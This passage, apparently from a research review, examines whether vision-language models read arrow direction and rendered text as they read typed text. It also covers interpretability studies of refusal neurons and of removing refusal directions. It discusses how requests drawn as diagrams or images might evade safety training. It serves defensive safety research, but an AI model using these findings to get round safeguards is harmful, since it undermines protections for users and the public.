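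The most direct test is to reverse an arrow and change nothing else. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) does this with UML class diagrams, which software engineers use to show how the parts of a program relate. In one diagram, the arrow means that an elephant is a kind of mammal, and reversing it makes the diagram say that a mammal is a kind of elephant.

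Both diagrams in a pair come with the same question, but the correct answer depends on the arrow. As with the fuse diagrams, a model that ignored the arrow could be right on at most one diagram in each pair, so its accuracies on the two versions could total at most 100%.

| Models | Usual direction (%) | Reversed arrow (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, average of four sizes | 59 | 19 | 78 |
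| Qwen3, average of four sizes | 79 | 53 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98 | 88 | 186 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 91 | 182 |

The InternVL3.5 result is consistent with models that ignore the arrow and sometimes answer "unknown", which counted as wrong. The Qwen3 models must have used the arrow some of the time, though they often relied on the names instead. GPT-5.4 did equally well in both directions, and the sum of its two accuracies implies that it was right on both diagrams in at least 82% of the pairs.

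This advantage shrank when the diagram contained three classes with every arrow reversed. GPT-5.4 scored 86% and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 65%. For the open models, the gap between the usual and reversed directions was about 50 points for relations where the names strongly suggest an answer, such as inheritance. The gap was 8 points for dependency, partly because the models did poorly on dependency even in the usual direction. Doubling the image size didn't close the gap, so small arrowheads are unlikely to be the main cause.

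### Newer models and larger diagrams

Asking about one arrow at a time can miss mistakes elsewhere in a diagram. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every node and connection in 1,200 diagrams, including workflows, circuits and food webs. They scored the lists with F1, which falls when a model leaves out a real connection or adds a false one. A reversed arrow usually counts as both a missing connection and a false one.

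GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on nodes and 81.1% on directed connections. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.1% on connections, and a related 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.7%. Diagrams in the collection have about 23 connections on average, so a score of 81% corresponds to roughly four missed connections and four false ones per diagram. *ChartArena* (2026) likewise reports that recovering the connections in a flowchart is harder than recognising its boxes, and that this ability separates strong models from weak ones.

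Training can considerably improve how well a model reads connections. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to list a diagram's nodes first, then the connections that start from a few nodes at a time. Its score on connections rose from 46.1% to 91.6%, higher than GPT-5.6's. But on diagrams from an outside collection, the trained model scored 68.6% on one type and 53.2% on another, and the second score was only 3.4 points above the untrained model's. Much of what it had learned was apparently specific to the training diagrams.

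The strongest models now have much less trouble with small drawings. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) asked Gemini models to transcribe a drawing and then answer a counting question about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash had transcribed the drawing perfectly in 115 of the 144 cases where it answered wrong, so most of its mistakes were in the counting.

With larger grids, reading became the main difficulty again. In a single reading, the model missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. Liu then had it read each grid a second time from a rotated copy and check any disagreements in close-up. This gave a perfect transcription for 86 of 96 grids, against 57 when the second reading used the same upright image. The orientation of a line can therefore affect whether a model detects it. The grids had no arrowheads, so the results cover only whether two points are connected, not the direction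 of the connection.

### When only the arrows make an instruction harmful

Suppose two diagrams contain the same boxes and one is harmful only because an arrow points the other way, as in the reversed fuse diagram. A model that identifies arrow direction no better than chance can't reliably treat them differently. If it answers both, that isn't evidence of a fault in its safety training. It would also tend to follow the most likely order given the labels, so its answer to the harmful diagram might describe the safe procedure.

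GPT-5.4 and similar models can read the arrows in small diagrams and could follow a harmful one. If such a model refused a typed instruction but carried it out when it was drawn as a three-box diagram, it would be unlikely that the model had failed to read the diagram's structure, especially if it could answer harmless questions about the same layout. Misreading is harder to rule out in larger diagrams, because even strong models get some connections wrong, and one wrong arrow can make a harmful procedure look harmless.

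The hidden states of a model like Qwen3-VL-8B might differ between the two diagrams even though its answers don't. If its refusals depended on that difference, the model would refuse only the harmful diagram, but Yoshida and colleagues' harmless questions don't test this. In their synthetic graphs, the direction signal was clearest after a typed question had named both nodes. A prompt that just asks the model to follow the chart names no boxes, so the signal could be weaker when the model would have to use it to decide whether to refuse. Researchers could check this by training direction probes on such prompts.

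## Is text in a picture processed like typed text?

Most flowcharts contain words as well as arrows. Safety training on typed text may also cover those words if the model represents them internally the same way as typed words. Otherwise, a harmful request might get past that training just because its words are in a picture. Text rendered as an image is the simplest test, because it has the same words in the same order as the typed version.

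### The same questions as text and as images

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images. The models were GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the seven benchmarks consist of typed questions about maths, science, general knowledge and programming, which the team rendered as black text on a white background. The other two use real documents (pages from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia).

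The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the last column of the table, the model transcribed the image and then received its own transcription as a typed question. The table leaves out two models that scored below 20% even on the typed problems.

| Model | Typed (%) | Image (%) | Own transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
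| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems, because it solved almost all of them from its own transcriptions, but it failed when it had to answer directly from the image. GPT-5.2 did worse with transcription, so the extra step can also introduce errors.

Gaps were smaller on other subjects. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 7.4 points on general knowledge and 0.7 on school science. On questions about scientific papers, it did better with images of the pages (70.8%) than with typed text (53.3%), perhaps because its training included many similar documents. Font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it the most.

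To explain the gap, Sun and colleagues examined 4,195 wrong answers and the length of the models' responses. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters when questions were typed and 32 when they were shown as images, too few to work through a maths problem. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% to 16.7% of mistakes, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. The team concludes that images make models reason less but don't damage their knowledge or logic.

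The error shares are weak evidence for this, because when the total number of mistakes rises, a type of mistake whose share stays the same also becomes more frequent. The response lengths and the transcription test support it better. Shorter reasoning could also affect safety if a model normally identifies harmful requests while reasoning about them, but none of the benchmarks contained any.

The team then trained two models to respond to images as they did to typed text. The training data paired each model's own correct solutions to typed problems with images of the same problems. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, with no loss on typed problems. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the visual tokens must already have encoded the words. Some of the benefit of training on maths extended to other subjects. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on images of general-knowledge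 questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%.

### How much of the gap comes from reading errors?

In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions. A third of the questions need only text, and the rest come with a picture. The team either typed each question or rendered it as a separate image. Across 18 representative models, rendering lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2 points on text-only questions and 10.5 points on questions with a picture. The second drop may be smaller because the picture helps a model guess the meaning of words it has misread.

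The gap varied widely between models. Across all questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 and NEO-9B-SFT lost 31.0. On the text-only questions, NEO's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The two tests also gave different results for the same model. GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points in Sun and colleagues' test on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, but 13.0 points on VISTA-Bench's text-only questions drawn from MMLU. Its scores on the typed questions also differed (92.3% and 83.2%), so differences in the teams' questions or settings probably explain some of the gap.

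Liu, Feng and colleagues measured the effect of reading errors by running the images through separate text-recognition programs and giving the models the output as typed text. With the best program, the overall gap shrank from 6.8 to 3.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 9.1 to 2.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. With an older program, Tesseract, the gap grew to about 25 points for both models.

The remaining two or three points more likely come from words or formatting that the program got wrong than from the model, which is receiving typed text by then. The team instead interprets them as a sign that models treat rendered and typed text differently even after recognition. The points that disappeared are more informative about the model because they include its own reading errors and any failure to make full use of what it had read.

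Transcription can also lose meaning that depends on layout. In Sun and colleagues' study, several models scored zero on programming questions when they worked from their own transcriptions, which the team suggests had lost the indentation. Transcribing a flowchart can also drop its arrows, as Zhang and colleagues' insurance example showed.

### Attention heads that read text

A model could be equally accurate on rendered and typed words while using different components to handle them. Each layer has several components called attention heads, and each head lets a token take in information from particular earlier tokens. Earlier research on language models identified retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage in a long typed text and help copy words from it into the answer.

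In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do the same with rendered text, which they called OCR (optical character recognition) heads. They hid a number or a sentence in a long passage, rendered the passage as several images and asked the model for the hidden text. A head scored a hit if it attended most strongly to the right part of the image while the model produced a correct piece of the answer. They counted a head as an OCR head if it did this consistently over 1,200 tests.

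The team measured the overlap with retrieval heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.35 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.13 for InternVL2-8B. They then switched off 20 heads at a time and tested the models on questions about document images and about typed passages.

| Heads switched off | Qwen2-VL, images | Qwen2-VL, typed | InternVL2, images | InternVL2, typed |
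|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 56.6 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 58.9 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 | 38.3 | 57.6 |

In both models, switching off OCR heads hurt performance much more on images than on typed text. Retrieval heads were less clearly specific to typed text. In Qwen2-VL, they mattered most for typed text but also helped with images. In InternVL2, switching them off made no difference on these typed passages but lowered the score on a second typed benchmark from 35.8 to 25.7. Baek and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head are distinct.

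Later work found more overlap between the heads used for text in pictures and those used for typed text. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, had models transcribe text, tables and formulas in full, whereas Baek and colleagues had asked for a single answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, between 13 and 17 of the top 20 heads for transcription were also among the top 20 for retrieving typed text. Switching off the retrieval heads raised the error rate for transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, and switching off the text-transcription heads lowered the score for retrieving typed text from 0.91 to 0.36.

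The newer Qwen3-VL-2B had a similar overlap but was harder to disrupt. Switching off its top 20 transcription heads left typed retrieval unchanged. Switching off 27 lowered retrieval from 1.00 to about 0.4 or less when the team chose the heads for tables or formulas, but only to 0.97 when they chose them for ordinary text. Huangfu and colleagues describe the correspondence as "substantial but incomplete".

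They also tested what the shared heads pass on, using pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept each head's attention fixed but replaced the information it took from that character with the information from the other image. This moved the model's prediction towards the other character much more than the same change in random heads did. Making the replacement elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. But the shift in prediction was never large enough to alter the model's output, so other components must also carry the character's identity.

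Li, Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026). They hid the same sentence in a long document, either typed or rendered as an image, and ranked attention heads by how much the question's tokens attended to that sentence. On average over six models, the top 5% of heads for typed text overlapped by 79% with those for rendered text and by 51% with those for ordinary images.

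The top heads for typed text in short documents and in very long ones overlapped by only 71%, so showing the sentence as an image changed the set of top heads less than lengthening the document did. Of the 58 top heads for typed text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B, so most of them predate the model's visual training.

These studies conflict less than they appear to. If Baek and colleagues' two sets had been equal in size, an overlap of 0.35 would mean that about half of each set was shared. Baek and colleagues also used different models and a different task. Together, the results suggest that models fetch words in pictures largely with heads they already used for typed words, plus some that specialise in images.

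None of this evidence covers arrows. Huangfu and colleagues counted attention to characters but not to table borders or other layout marks, and Li, Wang and colleagues list charts and diagrams among the cases their tests don't cover.

### Separate circuits for the same task

Before a head can retrieve a word from an image, earlier layers have to process the visual tokens. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares this processing with that of typed text in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. It uses five tasks, each with a typed and an image version: counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, locating coloured objects, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. Only the arithmetic task uses rendered text.

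For each version, the team looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and neurons that accounts for at least 80% of the model's performance. They divided each circuit into components that act on the data (the image or its typed equivalent), on the question, and on the last token, where the model produces its answer. After adjusting for chance, the typed and image circuits shared almost no components at the data, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, for an average of 18%. The image circuits were about twice as large on average, so the overlap could not have reached 100%.

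Different components can still do the same job. Both tasks still worked when the team exchanged the question parts or the last-token parts of the two circuits. Exchanging the data parts reduced performance to the level of random components. This held for all three models, including Gemma 3, whose language model saw images throughout its pre-training. Early training on both images and text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will process them with the same circuit.

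Nikankin and colleagues then tested when the data become similar by matching every visual token in each layer to the most similar token in the typed version. The similarity rose gradually and became high only in later layers, after the question and answer tokens had already received the image information they used.

To test whether this delay matters, they used a method called back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the visual tokens' hidden states from a late layer, and inserted them into an earlier layer on a second run. This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32% of the gap with typed text. Back-patching typed data usually helped less, so extra processing probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The remaining two-thirds of the gap must have other causes, or causes that back-patching can't fix.

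### When do the words become usable?

The point at which a model processes text in a picture varies with the model and the kind of text. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared hidden states for photographs containing signs or labels with hidden states for copies with the text painted out. They then removed the main directions of difference, one layer at a time, to see where this most damaged the model's reading.

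The layer at which the text in an image becomes usable varies with the model and the kind of image. The damage peaked at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, a quarter of the way through Phi-4, and at the second layer of InternVL3.5-4B. Removing the directions in InternVL's second layer also badly damaged its spatial reasoning, so that peak may not be specific to text. On other collections of images, Qwen3-VL-4B's peak moved to layer 30 for a general reading test and to layer 4 for infographics, which are the closest to diagrams.

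Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, challenge the idea that visual tokens take many layers to become similar to words. They identified the attention heads that four models need to read a word placed on a photograph. Most of these heads are in late layers. They then redirected the heads to parts of an image without any text. When the heads were directed at a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced "feathers".

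The team turned this into a way of reading any hidden state $a$. They combined the top 10% of these heads, a set $\mathcal{O}$, into one matrix and converted the result into a probability for each word:

$$p(a)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(La)\big),\qquad L=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{O}}W_O^{(l,h)}W_V^{(l,h)}.$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what head $h$ in layer $l$ passes on from a token it attends to, and the model normally uses $W_U$ in its final step to choose words. With this method, the team could read suitable words from visual tokens before any of the language model's layers had processed them. Without $L$, the readings from early layers were mostly noise.

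Decoding a word from the model's activations shows only a correlation, as with any probe. But when the team edited the part of the hidden state that these heads read, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod, so the model does use this information at some point.

This finding and Nikankin and colleagues' could both be true if word-like information makes up only a small part of each early visual token. Comparing whole vectors would then show little similarity to typed words, but the right matrix could still extract the information. The components that use it could still be mostly in later layers, where Feucht and colleagues found the reading heads.

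### One concept in prose, ASCII art and SVG code

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that a single feature can represent the same concept in several formats. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to detect in a model's hidden states. The researchers examined Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, using features from a middle layer.

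One feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes in a face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art), and to the circles that stand for eyes in SVG code, a text format for drawings. The code had no comments or labels to identify the parts. Other features responded to mouths, noses and ears across formats. Weakening a "smile" feature in Sonnet 4.5 as it drew a face made it draw a frown, so at least some of these features affect what a model produces.

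The eye feature depended on context. An "@" activated it only after earlier lines had suggested a face, and moving the eyes above the rest of the face stopped the activation. In a hand-drawn SVG dog, no nose feature activated until the researchers moved the nose's code after the code for the eyes. Reordering the code for shapes that don't overlap doesn't change an SVG picture, so these features seem to depend on the order of the text as well as on the positions it describes.

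ASCII art and SVG code are typed text and don't pass through a vision encoder. The study therefore shows that middle layers can represent a concept independently of its typed format, but it doesn't show that they can do this for pixels. Anthropic also did not investigate how the features become active. Still, a safety mechanism that depended on such features might detect a harmful concept in a typed drawing as well as in a sentence.

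### What could a safety mechanism in the middle layers detect?

Suppose a model's refusals depend on a signal at layer 18 of 36 that the model learned to produce from typed requests. The research suggests two ways a harmful request written as text in an image might fail to trigger that signal.

One possible explanation is late convergence, in which rendered words come to resemble typed words only in later layers. The harm signal would then be weak at layer 18 even if later layers captured the request's full meaning. The model could process the words early enough to answer the request but too late to refuse it. If so, a harm detector trained on typed text should do better on rendered text in deeper layers, and back-patching the visual tokens should strengthen the signal at layer 18.

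The other possibility is that rendered and typed words depend on different components throughout the model. In that case, a detector trained on typed text should do poorly on rendered text in every layer, while a detector trained on images might succeed. Moving the safety mechanism to a deeper layer wouldn't help, so developers would need to include harmful images in safety training.

The evidence for rendered text fits late convergence better, though the early processing is separate. The components that act on visual tokens are almost entirely different from those that act on typed data, but the attention heads that fetch the words overlap heavily, and the later parts of the circuits are interchangeable. Feucht and colleagues also found that word-like information is available early, so a detector that looked for it in the right part of the hidden state might work before the processing converges.

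Which tokens the refusal mechanism uses also matters. The hidden states at the visual tokens would be unlike those of typed words, but the last token could hold much the same information as for a typed request, provided that the model had already extracted the harmful words from the image. Steinberg and Gal's peaks at layers 4, 18 and 30 suggest that, even in one model, this could happen early enough for some images and too late for others. These predictions about refusal come from studies of harmless tasks, and the components behind refusal may behave differently.

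Even if a model processed words in a picture exactly as it processes typed words, that would not be enough for its safety training to cover diagrams. A mechanism that responded only to the words would treat the safe and dangerous fuse diagrams alike.

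## Does refusal respond to the typed words or to the image?

A vision-language model usually receives a typed question along with an image, so a refusal can depend on either. Many early safety tests didn't show which one caused a refusal. *VLSBench* (2024) points out that most examples in these tests put the harmful information in both the question and the image, so a model could refuse correctly without using the image.

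Older models did much worse when the harm was in the image. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared toxic text with toxic images of the same meaning. For sexual content, Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 70.6% of the texts but only 4.2% of the images.

Li and colleagues studied ten newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the typed question and the image independently to see how each affected refusal, then searched the models for neurons that cause refusal.

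### Three questions and eight kinds of image

The VISAFE-EVAL test set contains 472 harmful requests. The team collected 1,873 requests from two existing safety benchmarks, used language models to cut these to 992, and kept those that at least eight of the ten models refused as typed text. This selection partly explains the high refusal rates for typed requests, and the findings may not apply to requests that models often answer.

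Each intent comes with three typed questions. The first is the harmful request, and the second is an unrelated harmless question. The third is a neutral question that states that the image shows an activity and asks the model to "list steps in detail to perform this activity".

The team tested each question under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and an image of the harmful request written in a standard, handwritten or poster style. The harmful scenes came from one of the benchmarks or from an image generator. This gave about 11,300 tests per model, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

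The table shows the percentage of refusals. "Rendered" means the standard style.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, rendered | Harmless question, harmful scene | Harmless question, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
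| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

When the typed question was harmful, the image usually made little difference. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the time in all eight conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate dropped the most, from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful scene. In about half of the cases where it switched to complying, it mentioned the image first. InternVL3.5-8B's rate fell from 92.3% to 81.8% when the image repeated the typed request.

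The neutral question best tests whether the image triggers refusal, because its wording is harmless and the same for every intent. Across the ten models, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% for harmful scenes, with an average of 65%, and from 61.7% to 100% for rendered text, with an average of 88%. Plain rendered text therefore often triggers refusal even when the typed words are harmless.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can extract from the image. But a request rendered as text also states what the user wants, while a scene leaves the model to guess which activity the question means, and it might describe a harmless one. Such cases are hard to judge because GPT-4o graded the answers without the image and was instructed to count generic non-answers as refusals. Some of the gap between scenes and rendered text may therefore come from how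 clearly each conveys the request.

Reasoning before answering may also affect how often a model refuses harmful scenes. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of them and its thinking variant refused 50.8%, though both refused nearly all the rendered text.

When the same harmful scenes were paired with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal. However, the question had nothing to do with the image, so the models were right to answer it.

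Even those refusals were mostly not a response to harm in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions when they came with a harmful scene and 18.4% when they came with an ordinary photograph. Across the ten models, harmful scenes raised the refusal rate by only about four percentage points over ordinary photographs. Much of the rest seems to come from attaching any unrelated image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that even a blank image can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

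Refusal therefore depends on both the typed words and the image. A harmful scene has little effect when the question doesn't concern it, but often leads to refusal when the question asks the model to act on it.

### How to find a safety neuron

To explain these results, Li and colleagues looked for safety neurons. They define a neuron as a single number that one component of a layer produces. They searched the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, as well as the outputs of attention, and found most of the safety neurons in the MLP. They read each neuron's value at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer.

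They ran the search once with typed requests, 900 harmful and 900 harmless, and once with images. The image set, VISAFE-DETECT, has 2,417 harmful images and 2,417 safe ones, each paired with the neutral question. Of the harmful images, 86% are real photographs and 82.5% come from a single collection.

The first step narrows about a million neurons to a manageable number. For each component of each layer, the team trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful inputs that the model refused from safe inputs that it answered. They then measured how far each neuron's average value differed between the two groups, relative to its usual variation:

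$$d=\frac{m_{\text{refused}}-m_{\text{answered}}}{s}$$

Here $m_{\text{refused}}$ and $m_{\text{answered}}$ are the neuron's averages for the two groups, and $s$ combines the standard deviations of both. If this value and the neuron's weight in the probe had opposite signs, the team flipped the sign of the value. They kept neurons whose values were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the team used the top 500 in the next step.

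Labelling examples by the model's behaviour didn't fully separate refusal from harmful content, because the team discarded harmful inputs that the model answered and safe inputs that it refused. In the examples that remained, the model refused every harmful input and answered every safe one. A probe could therefore predict refusal just by detecting harmful content, such as weapons, so only the next step can show whether a neuron affects refusal.

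That step is a causal intervention, in which the team replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests. They measured the change in the probability that the answer would begin with the first token of one of 17 stock refusal phrases. After averaging this drop over 250 harmful inputs, they compared it with the drops for 300 control neurons:

$$Z_n=\frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n-\mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

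Here $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the neuron's average drop, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the controls. A statistical correction for testing many neurons limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

In the last step, the team looked for backup neurons, which become important only when others stop working. They fixed all the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, with new probes and controls, for up to three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in successive rounds.

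Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found independent evidence of backups in two text-only models. They identified 110 features that mattered for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, but 77 of them were inactive on the harmful prompts. Suppressing only the active features was much less effective than suppressing all 110, which suggests that the inactive features become active when the others are suppressed.

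Three rounds may not be enough to find every backup. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round found 30 text neurons, one more than the second.

### What happens without these neurons?

Li and colleagues found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. They found 0 to 9 visual safety neurons per model, even though the visual search covered an extra component. They then disabled each set by fixing its neurons at their safe averages.

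In the table, "typed harm" means results for the harmful question, averaged over all eight image conditions, and "image-only harm" means results for the neutral question with a harmful scene. The baselines are refusal rates in per cent, and the other figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Text / visual neurons | Typed harm: baseline | Text neurons off | Visual neurons off | Image-only harm: baseline | Text neurons off | Visual neurons off |
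|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8 | −72.0 | +6.4 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0 | −87.0 | −0.8 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0 | −27.0 | +0.6 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3 | −8.0 | −0.6 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9 | −40.0 | −1.4 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
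| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3 | −43.1 | +0.6 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3 | −48.9 | −0.8 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4 | −26.7 | – | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5 | −65.0 | – | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

Disabling the text neurons, which the team found using typed requests, lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by 43 points on average. It also lowered refusal of harmful requests given only as images in every model except GLM-4.1V, which already rarely refused them. The text neurons thus help models refuse harmful requests in images too, which is evidence against a completely separate mechanism for images.

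However, most refusals remained when the harmful content appeared only in the image. The average refusal rate fell from 65% to 46%, so about 70% of those refusals must depend on neurons that the search missed or on some other part of the model.

Disabling the visual neurons had little effect on refusal of typed harmful requests. Its effect was inconsistent when the harmful content appeared only in the image, with refusal rising in six of eight models. But the comparison with text neurons is unequal. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, 105 text neurons were disabled but only one visual neuron. Disabling 105 random neurons would be a useful control for damage caused by the size of the intervention. General damage is unlikely to explain the text result, though, because disabling the text neurons changed scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

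Disabling the visual neurons had a much larger effect on held-out images from VISAFE-DETECT, where it lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40.0 points, with a median of 17. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of held-out typed requests by a similar amount, 9.0 to 33.0 points, with a median of 18. The 40-point drop came from disabling a single visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A few neurons can therefore strongly affect whether a model refuses images from one collection, but the effect doesn't carry over to other images. Li and colleagues suggest that the visual neurons respond to surface features of the detection images. The change from mostly real photographs to benchmark and generated scenes could be part of the reason.

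The method may also make visual neurons harder to find, because the correction for multiple tests is more lenient when many neurons pass. With 500 candidates, a neuron that passes alone needs a $Z_n$ of about 3.7, but when 76 pass together, the weakest needs only about 2.4. This could exaggerate the difference between text and images, but it couldn't produce all of it.

Measuring refusal by stock opening phrases may also introduce bias. If a model describes an image before declining to help, the search could miss the neurons behind that refusal. The measure also complicates the text results, because when the team disabled the text neurons in Qwen3.5-9B, the model mostly kept refusing typed requests in VISAFE-EVAL, but in different words. The judged refusal rate fell only 9% as much as the rate of stock phrases.

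Gemma-4-31B is the strongest evidence that refusal of images doesn't depend on a few neurons. It responded to more than 90% of the harmful detection images with stock refusal phrases, yet the search found no visual neurons in it. The search found none in GLM-4.1V either, but that model refused only 5.7% of those images, so there was little refusal to explain.

### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues also compared text and images using directions in the hidden states. A direction combines many numbers, so this method can detect a signal that no single neuron carries. They used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, a method from linear algebra, to rank directions by how well they separate harmful from safe inputs. They then removed the top $k$ directions, $\mathbf v_1$ to $\mathbf v_k$, from each hidden state $h$ at one layer:

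$$h' = h-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h\cdot \mathbf v_i)\,\mathbf v_i$$

If refusal depends on only a few directions, removing them should have most of the effect, and removing more should add little. The team identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, and also removed random directions as a control. The table gives the changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentage points, and the difference between the effects of removing chosen and random directions.

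| Directions removed | Text: chosen | Text: random | Text: difference | Images: chosen | Images: random | Images: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

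The text effect levels off after about five directions, while the image effect keeps growing up to 50. Li and colleagues conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50, but the table doesn't support either number well.

For text, removing 100 directions lowered refusal by only seven points. Removing 500 lowered it by 27 points, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 1,000%, so the model had largely stopped working. If five directions contained the mechanism, removing them should have stopped most refusals. The curve may be flat because the intervention barely affected the mechanism, rather than because the mechanism is compact.

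The effect may be weak because the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs are not the ones that cause refusal, or because later layers restore information that the team removed at one layer. By contrast, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used an effective intervention on four open models, all tested with typed prompts. They removed a single direction, the refusal direction, at the layer where this changed the models' answers most.

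The evidence for a compact text mechanism is good only in GLM-4.1V. Removing five text directions lowered its refusal by 48 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 52. But the model refused images too rarely for a comparison. In the three Qwen3-VL models, removing five text directions lowered refusal by only two to seven points.

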